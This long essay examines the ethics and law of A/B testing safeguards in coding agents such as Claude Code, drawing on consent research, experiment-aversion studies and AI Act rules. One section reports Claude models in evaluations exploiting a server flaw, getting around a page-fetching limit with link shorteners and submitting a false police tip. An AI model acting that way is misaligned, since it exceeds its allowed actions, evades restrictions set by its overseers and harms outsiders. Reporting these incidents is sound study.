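Web companies rarely ask users before experimenting on them, and a company that kept some users on an old safeguard for six months probably would not ask either. In 2014 Facebook published a study in which it had altered how much emotional content more than half a million users saw. The dating site OkCupid then revealed that it had told some pairs of users they were good matches when its algorithm predicted the opposite. Both experiments caused outrage, which the bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, considers misguided.

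### If the company could give everyone either version

Meyer's main example is a chief executive who suspects that employees would save more for retirement if the company's annual letter told them what colleagues of their age were saving. If she adds the figures to everyone's letter or to no one's, she won't learn whether they help, because savings can change for other reasons. She can find out by sending each version to a random half of the staff. Yet people tend to object to the random split and not to sending everyone the same letter, whichever version it is. Meyer calls this the "A/B illusion", and *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) later documented it in surveys.

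The argument has four steps:

1. The company may give everyone version A.
2. It may give everyone version B.
3. A random split gives each person A or B, and nothing worse.
4. The split also shows which version is better, and the people who took part benefit from the answer.

When a company compares two safeguards that informed people consider adequate, all four steps of the argument hold. When it adds a safeguard, step 1 holds only while there is real doubt about whether the new one works. Once the evidence is good, withholding the safeguard from all users, or from half of them, would be negligent. When the company removes a safeguard that works, step 2 fails. The company can't justify removing it for half of its users by saying it could have removed it for everyone, because it had no good reason to do that either.

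Step 3 also has a weakness, because a change that reaches everyone, like Claude Code's question timer, is easier to notice than one that reaches a few users. If someone is in a small random group, the manual and their colleagues' advice may both describe the other version. The company can largely fix this by publishing a description of both versions.

Meyer defends experiments without consent only if they are low-risk, they study how a practice affects the people subject to it, and asking for consent would spoil the result rather than merely be inconvenient. Meyer also mostly compares a test with an untested launch, whereas an agent's maker can often replay recorded commands or use paid testers or volunteers. Medical ethics has a rule about such alternatives for challenge studies, in which researchers deliberately expose healthy volunteers to a disease. According to *Ethical Frameworks for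 Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025), the organisers should first verify that no other method would give an equivalent answer. The same rule would allow a live comparison of two classifiers that replays can't distinguish, but it would rule out most tests that remove a safeguard.

### A duty to find out

In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), Meyer calls some experiments morally obligatory. Companies affect their users' welfare every day, often without knowing how. If Facebook had conflicting evidence about whether its product harmed people and chose not to investigate, Meyer thinks it would arguably be exploiting them.

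This argument applies well to safeguards. Once Anthropic knew that users approved nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts, it had reason to doubt how well the prompts protected users. If it had kept the prompts without checking whether they worked, it would have left every customer relying on them.

However, a duty to find out doesn't determine which method the company should use. Anthropic's study with paid testers answered much of the question without removing any customer's safeguards. The duty supports a riskier test only if safer methods can't answer the question and the company would act on the answer. Meyer adds that a company which tests people without consent and then ignores an important result may have to publish it, so that users can decide for themselves.

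Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, express the trade-off as a sum:

value of a test = expected information gain − expected ethical harm − expected cost

The harm term in the formula is a weighted sum of different kinds of harm, such as loss of privacy or unfair treatment. If a company tests removing a safeguard that it intends to keep whatever the result, the information has little use, and the formula probably gives a negative value. The formula is less useful when people disagree about the weights, which the company would normally set. It also assumes that enough information can make up for any harm, which people who object on grounds of consent deny.

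### Respect for persons

The modern idea of consent grew out of medical abuses. *Recovering the History of Informed Consent* (Sedenberg and Hoffmann, 2016) describes how, in 1898, the German physician Albert Neisser injected sex workers, without their consent, with serum from syphilis patients to see whether it prevented the disease. Partly in response, a Prussian directive of 1900 required "unambiguous consent", after an explanation of the possible harms, for any intervention that was not meant to diagnose, heal or immunise.

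In 1979 a US national commission published the Belmont Report, which is still the usual starting point for research ethics. It has three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and limiting harm) and justice (sharing the burdens and benefits fairly). Respect for persons means treating people as able to run their own lives, so they should enter research voluntarily and with adequate information.

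The objection to experimenting without consent doesn't depend on anyone getting hurt. Suppose a company secretly removes a developer's permission prompts. If the developer had known, they might have run the agent on a copy of the project or watched it more closely. The company made a decision about risk that belonged to the developer, and used the consequences as data. That is true even if no files are lost, so a low incident count doesn't answer the objection.

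Meyer replies that nobody consents to an untested launch either. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who drafted the Belmont Report, argued in 2010 that its line between research and ordinary practice had left research subjects overprotected and patients underprotected. Meyer would say the same of a company's users. Meyer's reply is a good one to anyone who would accept the same change as a routine update. It fails against someone who thinks the company should also ask users before weakening a safeguard for everyone, because on that view the launch is wrong too and can't be used to justify the test.

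How much consent matters depends on what people would say if asked. Few users would have a reason to prefer one of two equally good classifiers. Some would want a promising new safeguard immediately, and the company could let them have it. Most would probably refuse to lose a safeguard that works. If the company doesn't ask because it expects them to refuse, it already knows that they don't accept the risk.

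### Power and profit

In response to Meyer's article, the researcher Mary L. Gray said that experiments are less appealing to people who have fared badly in them. When a company tests an agent this way, it knows how the versions differ, how risky each one is and which users have it. A user who loses files knows none of this and can't tell whether the experiment caused the loss, so they can hardly ask for compensation and may blame themselves. Many users also can't switch to another agent, because their employer chose this one.

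Meyer answers that the company has this power with or without experiments, and that an untested policy is as much a risk to vulnerable users. That is true of the power to change the product, but a random test also keeps secret who has which version. The company could end that secrecy by showing users their version in the settings screen.

The law professor Ryan Calo objected that firms sometimes experiment to extract more money from their customers. Meyer excludes such tests from the defence, but motives are often mixed. Suppose a cheaper classifier saves one cent per session, or $100,000 over 10 million sessions. If it also doubles an incident rate of 1 in 10,000, it causes 1,000 extra incidents. If each incident costs users $500, they lose $500,000, but a company that bears none of that loss still saves $100,000.

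Comparing the two classifiers isn't wrong just because the company wants to save money, since a cheaper one that is equally safe could lower prices. But the company should set a limit on harm before it sees the results, so that it can't accept more harm for the sake of the savings. Removing prompts to see whether more people come back is much harder to defend. Some users would like fewer prompts, but they can usually turn them off themselves, and leaving them on is some evidence that a user wants them.

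### Equipoise and minimal risk

Equipoise can exist even when individual engineers favour one option. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that a trial can be fair to patients if experts disagree about which treatment is better, even if an individual doctor has a favourite. A team that has just built a new classifier will usually believe in it, but a random split is still fair if other engineers who have seen the evidence have serious doubts. Equipoise alone doesn't remove the need for consent, however, and patients in a drug trial still sign a consent form when nobody knows which drug is better.

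Research ethics boards can waive consent in some cases. Sen and colleagues list four conditions for a waiver, taken from the 2009 text of the US rules. Many companies don't have to follow these rules, but the conditions are a useful test of whether it is ethical to experiment on safeguards without consent.

| Condition for a waiver | Comparing | Adding | Removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The research poses no more than minimal risk | Likely, if both versions are adequate | Likely, if existing protection is adequate | No, if the safeguard prevents serious harm |
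| The waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare | Likely | Doubtful once evidence favours the new safeguard | No, because people would have taken precautions |
| The research is impracticable without the waiver | Sometimes | Seldom, because volunteers can be randomized | Seldom, because testers can face fake commands |
| People receive relevant information afterwards, where appropriate | Possible | Possible | Essential, so that people can look for damage |

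Minimal risk roughly means risk no greater than that of daily life or a routine medical examination. A developer who opens five sessions a day opens 100 in a month of 20 working days. If a test doubles an incident rate of 1 in 10,000 sessions, that developer has an extra 1% chance of an incident over the month. At a base rate of one in a million, the extra chance is 0.01%. A 1% chance of an incident is an everyday risk if the incident is a lost draft, but not if it is a lost customer database.

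It is fairer to judge the experiment by how much worse off the developer is than they would have been outside it, and by how bad the harm would be. The company might argue that the developer already ran a 1% risk by using the agent, so the experiment adds only an everyday amount. That reasoning would let a company add more risk in a test the more dangerous its product already is.

### Holdouts from protective measures

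A holdout can satisfy equipoise at first and lose it within days. Suppose an agent loses a user's files in one of every 10,000 sessions, and a new check prevents half of these losses. A company with a million sessions a day gives the check to everyone except a random 5%. After about a week, the company has an 80% chance of having enough data to show that the check works. By then, the holdout group has suffered about 16 losses that the check would have prevented. If the company keeps the holdout for six months, the total rises to about 455.

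Only what the company learns about slow changes in behaviour can justify the other 439 losses. But everyone now knows which group is better protected, so the justification from the first week no longer applies. The company could instead ask for volunteers willing to go without the check, tell them how much it helps and let them leave at any time. It would learn less from volunteers than from a random group, but what a random group would add does not seem enough to justify hundreds of avoidable losses among people who never agreed to take part.

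A company that runs a long holdout should at least decide in advance how much evidence is enough to end it. Otherwise each extra month will look useful to the analysts, who do not suffer any harm it causes.

### Do terms of service count as consent?

Sedenberg and Hoffmann report that many companies have abandoned informed consent as unworkable online and rely instead on notices and privacy policies that are often impenetrable. A guide issued by the US health department in 1971 shows how far such notices fall short. It lists six parts of informed consent:

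- an explanation of the procedures, including which are experimental
- the risks and discomforts
- the expected benefits
- any alternatives that might be better for the person
- an offer to answer questions
- the freedom to withdraw at any time

A clause that says only that the company may test new features doesn't fully meet any of the six requirements. The user doesn't learn that the features include the check that stops the agent from deleting files, or that one version of that check may be weaker. An employee may never have seen the terms, because the employer accepted them.

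Broad consent is probably enough for a test that compares two adequate safeguards. Software changes every few days, nobody wants to sign a form for each update, and people who accept the terms know, or should know, that the product will vary. A full explanation of such a test would hardly change anyone's decision. Broad consent isn't enough for a test that removes a safeguard, because people who agree to receive changing software haven't agreed to receive less protection than the manual describes.

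Claude Code users can turn off feature flags, which is close to a right to withdraw. But they have to know the setting exists, and using it can also change their safeguards. Sen and colleagues include withdrawal "without penalty" among the standards for challenge studies, so a better design would let people leave experiments without changing anything else.

### Would telling people spoil the test?

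Telling people about an experiment could change the behaviour it measures. In Meyer's example of the retirement letters, employees who knew that the company was sending different letters to see who saved more might change their savings for that reason. With an agent, the effect of telling users depends on what the company wants to measure. It should make little difference to how often a classifier misses a dangerous command. But if the company is measuring whether people still check the agent's work, telling them that their prompts may be missing will probably make them check more.

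Suppose a weaker safeguard would double incidents from 1 to 2 per 10,000 sessions, but people who know about the test are careful enough that incidents rise only to 1.5. The company then needs about 785,000 sessions per arm to detect the difference instead of 236,000, so the test is slower but still useful. If the company would announce the change when it launched, it needs to measure the effect on people who know about it.

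A company can also announce that it is testing two versions of a safeguard, describe both, give the dates and let people opt out, without telling anyone which version they have. The announcement affects both arms alike, so the comparison remains fair for the people who stay. Anthropic told its paid testers less, hiding the purpose of the study. This exposed them to no danger, because the commands were fake, so Anthropic mainly owed them an explanation afterwards.

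Meyer supports explaining experiments to people afterwards (debriefing) and says that some managers refuse because they fear outrage. Debriefing an agent's users has a practical use that it lacked in Facebook's study. A user who learns that a file check was off in March can compare their files with a backup and change any passwords the agent could read. If the company won't tell users even after the experiment, it leaves them exposed to damage they could still repair.

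### People who never used the agent

A user can accept a risk to their own files, but cannot accept one on behalf of a colleague, a customer or the owner of a website that the agent visits. Even if every user gave fully informed consent, some of the people at risk would not have been asked. Medical challenge studies raise the same problem when a volunteer might infect others. Sen and colleagues say that organisers of these studies should monitor for spread beyond the participants and tell the participants about the danger to other people.

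Software researchers have already experimented on people without their consent. In 2021, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent flawed patches to the Linux kernel project, without telling its maintainers, to study how open-source projects review code. The maintainers had not agreed to be studied, and if a flaw had reached a release, people who had never heard of the study would have been running it. Gupta and colleagues cite Tesla, whose live tests of self-driving systems on California roads drew criticism over crashes. Even if the person behind the wheel agrees to such a test, it also involves nearby drivers who can't consent.

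Requiring consent from every outsider an agent might affect would be too strict. Agents put outsiders at some risk whenever anyone uses them, and a company that had to ask them all could never improve a safeguard, which would leave outsiders worse off. A more workable rule would allow an experiment only if it is not expected to raise outsiders' risk above that of the ordinary product. Adding a safeguard usually meets this rule, as does comparing two adequate ones, but removing a safeguard breaks it unless the safeguard did nothing for outsiders.

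Even a test that compares two versions needs to count harm to outsiders separately. Suppose version A causes 60 losses to users and 40 harms to outsiders per million sessions, and version B causes 30 and 70. The totals are equal, but if the company counts only its customers' complaints, B appears to halve the harm. In fact, B has moved 30 incidents from users to outsiders, who have no way to complain. Gupta and colleagues warn more generally that two tests can have the same expected harm and distribute it very differently.

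Someone other than the experimenters should therefore review the plan. Meyer recommends advance review of tests that people can't consent to. Meyer also sees an advantage in US ethics boards over panels of company insiders, because each board must include a member from outside the institution and one who is not a scientist. Such members have no stake in the product and might ask about the website owner. But Meyer admits that boards block good studies, approve bad ones, and rarely check what researchers do after approval.

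### When tests reached outsiders

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic described several cases in which its testing and internal use had affected outsiders, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. None was an A/B test on customers. Claude models exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around a limit on fetching pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies.

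Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through an online form. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it came to a page about the murder. It wrote that it might have information about the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model as writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

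The tip never reached the police, who later found it in the site's records, marked as spam. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, which seems right for this one. But a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or pointed them towards an innocent person, and the victim's family had no say in the test.

The delay is more troubling. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police say they heard about it nine days after that, on 7 October. They called the delay "unacceptable". A promise to notify outsiders promptly would have saved at most those nine days, because Anthropic first had to notice that its test had affected anyone. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents or the share of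 runs in which they occurred, so outsiders can't work out how often such incidents happen.

One argument for testing on the real web is that customers will use agents there, and it is better for the maker to find bad behaviour before they do. A copy of the police form on a private server would have revealed the false tip equally well. But Claude Mythos Preview also found a flawed script on a university's server and used it to run commands. That would have been harder to reproduce, because nobody building a copy of the server would have known to include the flaw. Anthropic has nevertheless turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has accepted less realistic tests in the meantime, which is reasonable when the people at risk can't refuse.

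Other evaluations come closer to removing a safeguard. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The safeguards that normally limit hacking were off, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. Because the task was to attack a network, that rate is weak evidence about ordinary coding sessions.

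Four earlier incidents happened because a misconfiguration connected models to the internet during an evaluation that was supposed to be offline. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The released models' safeguards against hacking were also off in this evaluation. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which happened in January and was discovered in August.

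Evaluators often have good reason to switch safeguards off, because they need to know what a model can do without them. They can protect outsiders by disconnecting the test from the internet and checking that it is disconnected. A company that removes a safeguard from its customers' agents can't isolate them this way, because customers need the agents to work on real systems.

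## How people react to experiments run on them

Psychologists disagree about why people get angry when they learn that a company has experimented on them. Some have found that many people dislike the experiment itself, even when they would accept either version being given to everyone. Others have found that people object only when they dislike one of the versions. If the first finding is right, a company may face objections even when it compares two adequate safeguards. Whichever finding is right, it should expect objections to a test that removes a safeguard.

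### Objecting to the test but not to its arms

Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. Each person read a short story about a decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist to prevent deadly infections from catheters. Some of the 413 participants read that the director had the checklist printed on every doctor's badge, and others read that the director put it on a poster in every room. The rest read that the director ran an experiment, assigning patients at random to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. The average rating was 3.93 for the badge, 4.35 for the poster and 2.74 for the experiment.

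Researchers often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Here d was 0.94 between the badge and the experiment, and 1.32 between the poster and the experiment.

The effect was smaller outside hospitals. It appeared in six of seven other scenarios, with an average d of 0.44. In the scenario closest to AI, about the design of autonomous vehicles, about 12% of participants objected to one design, 19% to the other and 28% to an experiment comparing them. Healthcare workers reacted to the hospital scenarios much as the public did.

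In four of the studies, the researchers also sorted people's comments by the reasons they gave. Of those who read about an experiment, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% said this about a policy imposed on everyone, although none of the stories mentioned consent. Another 24% complained about "experimenting" or treating people like guinea pigs. Explaining that the director would use the results to choose the better option made almost no difference.

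### Comparing the test with its worst arm

*Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019) reached the opposite conclusion, based on six studies of corporate experiments. When participants accepted every policy in an experiment, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one of the policies unacceptable, they also rejected the experiment, but they objected to it less strongly than to the policy itself.

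Mislavsky and colleagues (2018) described one of the designs in *Known arm within experiment*, a preregistration filed before collecting data. They planned to ask 1,000 regular Amazon customers about recommending either the most highly rated products or the most profitable ones. Some would read that Amazon had chosen one of these approaches for everyone, and others that it was running an experiment. Most would also learn which version they had received, which would put them closer to a real user's position than the hospital stories do.

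Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, explain how the two sets of results can differ. Suppose a host can serve all the guests a dessert with dairy or one with peanuts. If 30% of the guests can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 30% will object to each dessert, but 60% will object to a random choice between them, even if none of them dislikes randomness.

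The figures for autonomous vehicles fit this explanation. If different people objected to each design, about 31% disliked at least one, more than the 28% who objected to the experiment. Dietvorst and colleagues re-analysed seven of the scenarios by pairing ratings of the two policies as though one person had given both. The average rating was then 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the lower-rated policy in each pair, so the aversion to experiments had disappeared.

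They could not explain the results for the hospital checklist scenario and one about blood pressure drugs in the same way, but they thought both scenarios were flawed. In the checklist scenario, readers learn only in the experiment version that the director knows of two life-saving reminders and withholds one from each patient.

### When the same people rate everything

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, settled part of the dispute by asking 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. These ratings allow two measures, which can produce different results for the same person. If someone gives policy A a 5, policy B a 2 and the experiment a 3, they have rated the experiment below the average of the two policies (3.5), which researchers call an A/B effect. But they do not show "experiment aversion"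 in the stricter sense, which requires rating the experiment below their own lowest-rated policy.

All five scenarios produced an A/B effect, and four also produced experiment aversion, with d between 0.24 and 0.39. Those four included genetic testing and retirement plans, where the re-analysis had found no aversion. The exception was again autonomous vehicles, where the experiment averaged 3.62 and each person's worst policy averaged 3.31. Across all five scenarios, 24% of people objected to the experiment but to neither policy.

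Opinions were also more divided than the averages suggest. Of the three options, 44% of people thought the experiment was the worst and 37% thought it was the best. A company that reads only complaints would not learn about the second group.

Later studies disagree about how general experiment aversion is. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven studies by Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis, who found aversion in an exact repeat of an original study but no general aversion in six variations. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the variations changed several things at once, including the tense of the story and the number of hospitals people had to judge. Nobody can tell which change mattered, and some measures did show aversion.

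People's reactions also depend on what the experiment tests. In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,909 members of the public and 2,149 clinicians during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28–57% rated the experiment below both of the options it compared. Members of the public showed little aversion to trials of COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, and 65% ranked a trial of two vaccines as the best choice. Vogt and colleagues suggest that people accept a trial more readily when they can see that nobody knows the answer yet. If that is right, people may be more willing to accept an A/B test of two classifiers if the agent's maker admits that it doesn't know which is safer.

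It seems that some people do dislike experiments as such, but that how many do depends heavily on the subject and the wording.

### What the results imply for safeguards

None of these studies asked about coding agents, so the predictions below are extrapolations.

| Test | If people judge a test by its worst arm | If many people also dislike experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two adequate safeguards | Few objections | Objections from a sizeable minority who would accept either safeguard |
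| Adding a safeguard | Few objections, unless people think everyone should have it already | Some objections even if the benefit is in doubt |
| Removing a safeguard that works | Strong objections, but weaker than if the company removed it for everyone | Strong objections, perhaps as strong as if the company removed it for everyone |

The bottom right cell is the least certain, because Meyer, Heck and their colleagues deliberately chose policies that most people found acceptable. *Critical Condition*, however, included unacceptable ones. In Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn gives the example of an employer who fines staff for not going to the gym. People would object to an experiment with the fine because they object to the fine itself. He thinks they would be angrier if the employer fined everyone, since someone might at least learn something from an experiment.

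Simonsohn advises companies to survey users about each policy before testing it. A survey needs about 345 people per group to distinguish an objection rate of 28% from one of 19% with 80% power, and none of them has to use the weaker safeguard, as some users would in a live test.

However, the survey has to describe the risk. Many people would give up permission prompts if asked only whether they want fewer interruptions. Their answer would mean more if the question included the risk, for example that the change might raise the chance of losing files from 1 in 10,000 sessions to 2 in 10,000.

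### Approving of an experiment and choosing one

People also choose experiments more often than they approve of them. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked Germans about a programme that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. The programme could send every household a new letter, put a reminder inside every household's refrigerator, or run an experiment that randomly assigned households to one or the other. Only 39% thought the experiment was the most morally appropriate option, but when people were asked which option they would choose, or would want a policymaker to choose, 61% picked the experiment.

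The researchers then gave another 500 people a real decision. Each knew their vote might determine what happened to 200 households, and 72% chose the experiment. Among 75 policymakers and practitioners, 67% did. People can therefore be willing to experiment even when surveys find moral disapproval.

This supports testing safeguards less than it first appears to. The voters were deciding for other people, and some could earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a reason to want the information. They also risked nothing worse than a less effective reminder, whereas a developer who let a company test weaker protection would be risking their own files.

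### Facebook, 2012–2014

The Facebook study that caused outrage in 2014 altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012. Facebook hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some of their friends' negative posts from another. For every 10,000 words they wrote, people who saw fewer positive posts used about 10 fewer positive words and 4 more negative ones. The largest effects had a Cohen's d of about 0.02, a tenth of the 0.2 that researchers usually call small.

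The reaction was far out of proportion to the measured effect. Esade reports that editorials accused the company of using people as guinea pigs, and that several other companies stopped working with academics on experiments. The journal that published the study added an expression of concern about consent.

Simonsohn thinks people were angry because Facebook had made some feeds sadder, and would have been angrier if it had done so to everyone. That is plausible, but press coverage can't confirm it, since people who don't mind an experiment rarely write editorials. Meyer and colleagues give an example that fits his explanation less well. The education company Pearson tested versions of its teaching software with and without encouraging messages, and drew public criticism. Meyer and colleagues knew of no one who had objected to the earlier software, which had no such messages. (Students who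 got no encouragement attempted more problems.)

The small average effect was also little reassurance to anyone who had been depressed that week, because the average can be close to zero even when a few people are seriously harmed.

### The University of Zurich on Reddit, 2025

Researchers at the University of Zurich caused a similar outcry by testing whether AI could change people's minds on Reddit. Over about four months, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments to r/changemyview, a forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some comments were written as if by a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers first used a separate language model to guess the person's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

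The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and neither the members nor the moderators knew about the study until it was over. The moderators made it public in April 2025. In a draft of the results, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. After protests, the researchers decided not to publish the study.

The researchers argued that the risk of AI manipulation made the subject important, that they had checked each comment before posting it, and that asking for consent would have made the study impractical. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a copy of the forum's posts, without sending anything to the forum's members. That method could not have shown how people behave when they don't suspect they are talking to a machine, but it didn't deceive anyone.

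This episode is weak evidence that people dislike randomization. Few members would have accepted fake rape survivors on the forum permanently, so the worst-arm rule predicts the anger well. The episode does show that a good research question won't placate people who feel deceived, which matters to a company that hopes to justify a secret test by its results.

### Claude Code's plan mode, 2026

On 14 March 2026, a developer complained in *Please do not A/B test my workflow* (ramoz, 2026) that Anthropic was A/B testing Claude Code's plan mode on paying users. He objected to silent experiments on a tool he relied on for work. He later removed technical details from the post, so outsiders have less to check. The complaint is therefore better evidence of how professional users react than of how the test affected their plans.

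A few months earlier, Ronacher (2025) had examined plan mode and found mainly an extra prompt and a file containing the plan. He could see nothing else that prevented edits, although Anthropic's training course says that plan mode itself blocks them. If Ronacher was right, a test that rewrote the prompt could have altered the only thing preventing the agent from making edits. Even if the harness does block edits, a worse plan would still give the engineer less to review before accepting it.

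The first person to reply on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, thought that comparing Anthropic to Meta went too far and that A/B tests are not wrong in themselves. But he considered it unacceptable for a test to make the model much less effective, as this one appeared to have done. His view is close to the rule in *Critical Condition*, since he objected to one arm of the experiment and not to the experiment as a whole.

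Another participant disagreed, because AI already has a serious problem with reproducibility. Others worried that hidden tests would ruin attempts to measure how well Claude Code works in an organisation over time. Suppose a developer writes new project instructions that raise the agent's success rate from 70% to 75%. If Anthropic moves the developer's account that same week to a test arm that lowers success by 10 points, the rate falls to 65%, and the developer throws away instructions that work.

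This objection applies even when both versions are equally good on average, because one may suit a particular team much better. Anthropic could remove most of the problem by showing users which version they have.

In the discussion of ramoz's complaint, one defender of the tests asked whether critics would really want to freeze Claude Code for a year, given how much the models had improved since the previous November. Within about five hours of the complaint, someone had replied by asking where to sign up. Both have a point, but a company can release improvements on announced dates and tell customers what they are using, so people don't have to choose between hidden tests and an old model.

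People outside a test can object too. In April, Willison reported an outcry after Anthropic's pricing page stopped including Claude Code in the $20 plan. Anthropic's head of growth said it was a test on about 2% of new sign-ups, and the company changed course within hours. Most people who complained can't have been in the test, but they could see where the policy might lead.

### How much weight attitudes deserve

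Surveys are good evidence of what people expect, and a hidden test is more dangerous if most users expect everybody to have the same safeguards. Surveys can also show whether people would agree to a particular test if asked, which is directly relevant to whether a company may run it without asking them.

These surveys are poor evidence of whether an experiment is right, because a small change of method can change the results a lot. For the autonomous vehicles, 42% of the Americans surveyed by Heck and colleagues ranked the experiment as the best option, but only 21% of the Germans surveyed by Chlond and colleagues picked it as the most morally appropriate. A company that could choose between those two questions could make support look much higher or lower.

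A common objection can also be mistaken. In *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, published in Nautilus, Meyer argues that refusing to experiment leaves decisions to the intuitions of whoever happens to be in charge. But some objectors may just want to know what they are using, which is a consistent position.

If 90% of users are happy to test an agent without a file check, the company has good reason to invite them to volunteer, but it doesn't have permission to test it on the other 10%. Vogt and colleagues report from separate work that people object less to a described experiment when the description says everyone in it has consented, though some still object. A company can therefore expect fewer objections if it asks first.

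## What the law requires

The law seldom requires a company to get its users' consent before running an A/B test on them. US research rules mostly apply to federally funded research, the EU's rules on testing AI concern high-risk systems that are not yet on the market, and the newest US state laws concern catastrophes. A company that secretly weakens an agent's safeguard faces more legal risk under ordinary consumer law, because the change may contradict what it has told customers about the product.

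### The Common Rule

The Common Rule, the main US federal policy on research with human subjects, normally requires researchers to get participants' informed consent and an institutional review board's approval. HHS, the US health department, says that its regulations draw largely on the Belmont Report and that 14 other departments and agencies adopted the same core text in 1991.

The rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, according to the Social Security Administration's *§ 431.101. To what does this policy apply?* If a company pays for a test of its own product, the rule usually doesn't apply, however risky the test is. Facebook's study of emotional posts fell outside it for this reason. The rule also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so a company could argue that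 a test meant only to choose between two classifiers is not research.

The rule could still apply to an agent's maker if a federal grant paid for the test. A university partner might also have to follow it, or might choose to apply it to all its studies. The rule also covers research by federal employees, so an agency that compared two classifiers on its own programmers might need approval for a test that the agent's maker could run without approval.

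### The DETOUR Act

In July 2023, four US senators introduced a bill that would have put consent rules on large companies' own experiments. The U.S. Congress' *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2023), or DETOUR Act, applied to any company with an online service that had more than 100 million logged-in users in a 30-day period. For the experiments it covered, the company would have had to:

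- get each user's express consent, which could not come from a clause in the general terms of service
- tell the users involved the general purpose of the research at least every 90 days
- tell the public, equally often, about any such research meant to promote engagement or sales
- let people leave after they had agreed to take part
- set up an independent review board with the power to reject an experiment

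The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would have enforced these duties. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2023) lists the bill as having died in committee on 3 January 2025.

The bill would probably not have covered a test of a permission classifier anyway, because it applied only to behavioural or psychological experiments designed to alter or manipulate users' emotions. Even the test of the flattering GPT-4o update might have fallen outside it, since OpenAI does not appear to have intended the flattery.

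An earlier version was much broader. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chart 1 Federal Privacy Bills* (2023) quotes a ban on dividing users into groups for any "behavioral or psychological experiment or research" without their informed consent. The U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act*, an earlier draft, defined such research to include studying people's observable actions. That definition would probably have covered a test of whether people approve more commands under a new prompt, as well as a large share of ordinary web experiments.

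### Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI for the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education, employment and critical infrastructure. The EU AI Act's *Article 60* lets a company try out a high-risk system on real people before putting it on the market, if it follows these steps:

1. The company writes a testing plan, which covers the test's objectives, methods, location, population, duration and monitoring.
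2. It sends the plan to the market surveillance authority (the regulator) in the country where the test will take place. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
3. It registers the test under an EU-wide identification number.
4. It obtains informed consent from the people taking part.
5. It runs the test, under qualified supervision, for no longer than necessary and for six months at most. It can add another six months if it first notifies the authority and explains why.
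6. If a serious incident occurs, it reports the incident and fixes the problem immediately, or else suspends or ends the test.

The company is liable under existing law for any damage the test causes.

To obtain consent under Article 61, the company must explain the nature and objectives of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause, before anyone takes part, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*. It must also tell people how long the test will last and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Neither article appears to require the company to reveal which version each person has, so a randomized test is possible.

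A participant can withdraw at any time, without giving a reason or suffering any detriment, and can have their personal data deleted.

Reversibility would be the hardest condition for an agent to meet. Article 60 allows a test only if the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded". An employer can ignore a bad hiring recommendation, but if an agent sends a message or deletes a file that has no backup, nobody can undo it. A company testing a weaker safeguard might have to use it only for commands the company can undo, for example by saving a copy of the project before each one.

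### When the articles apply

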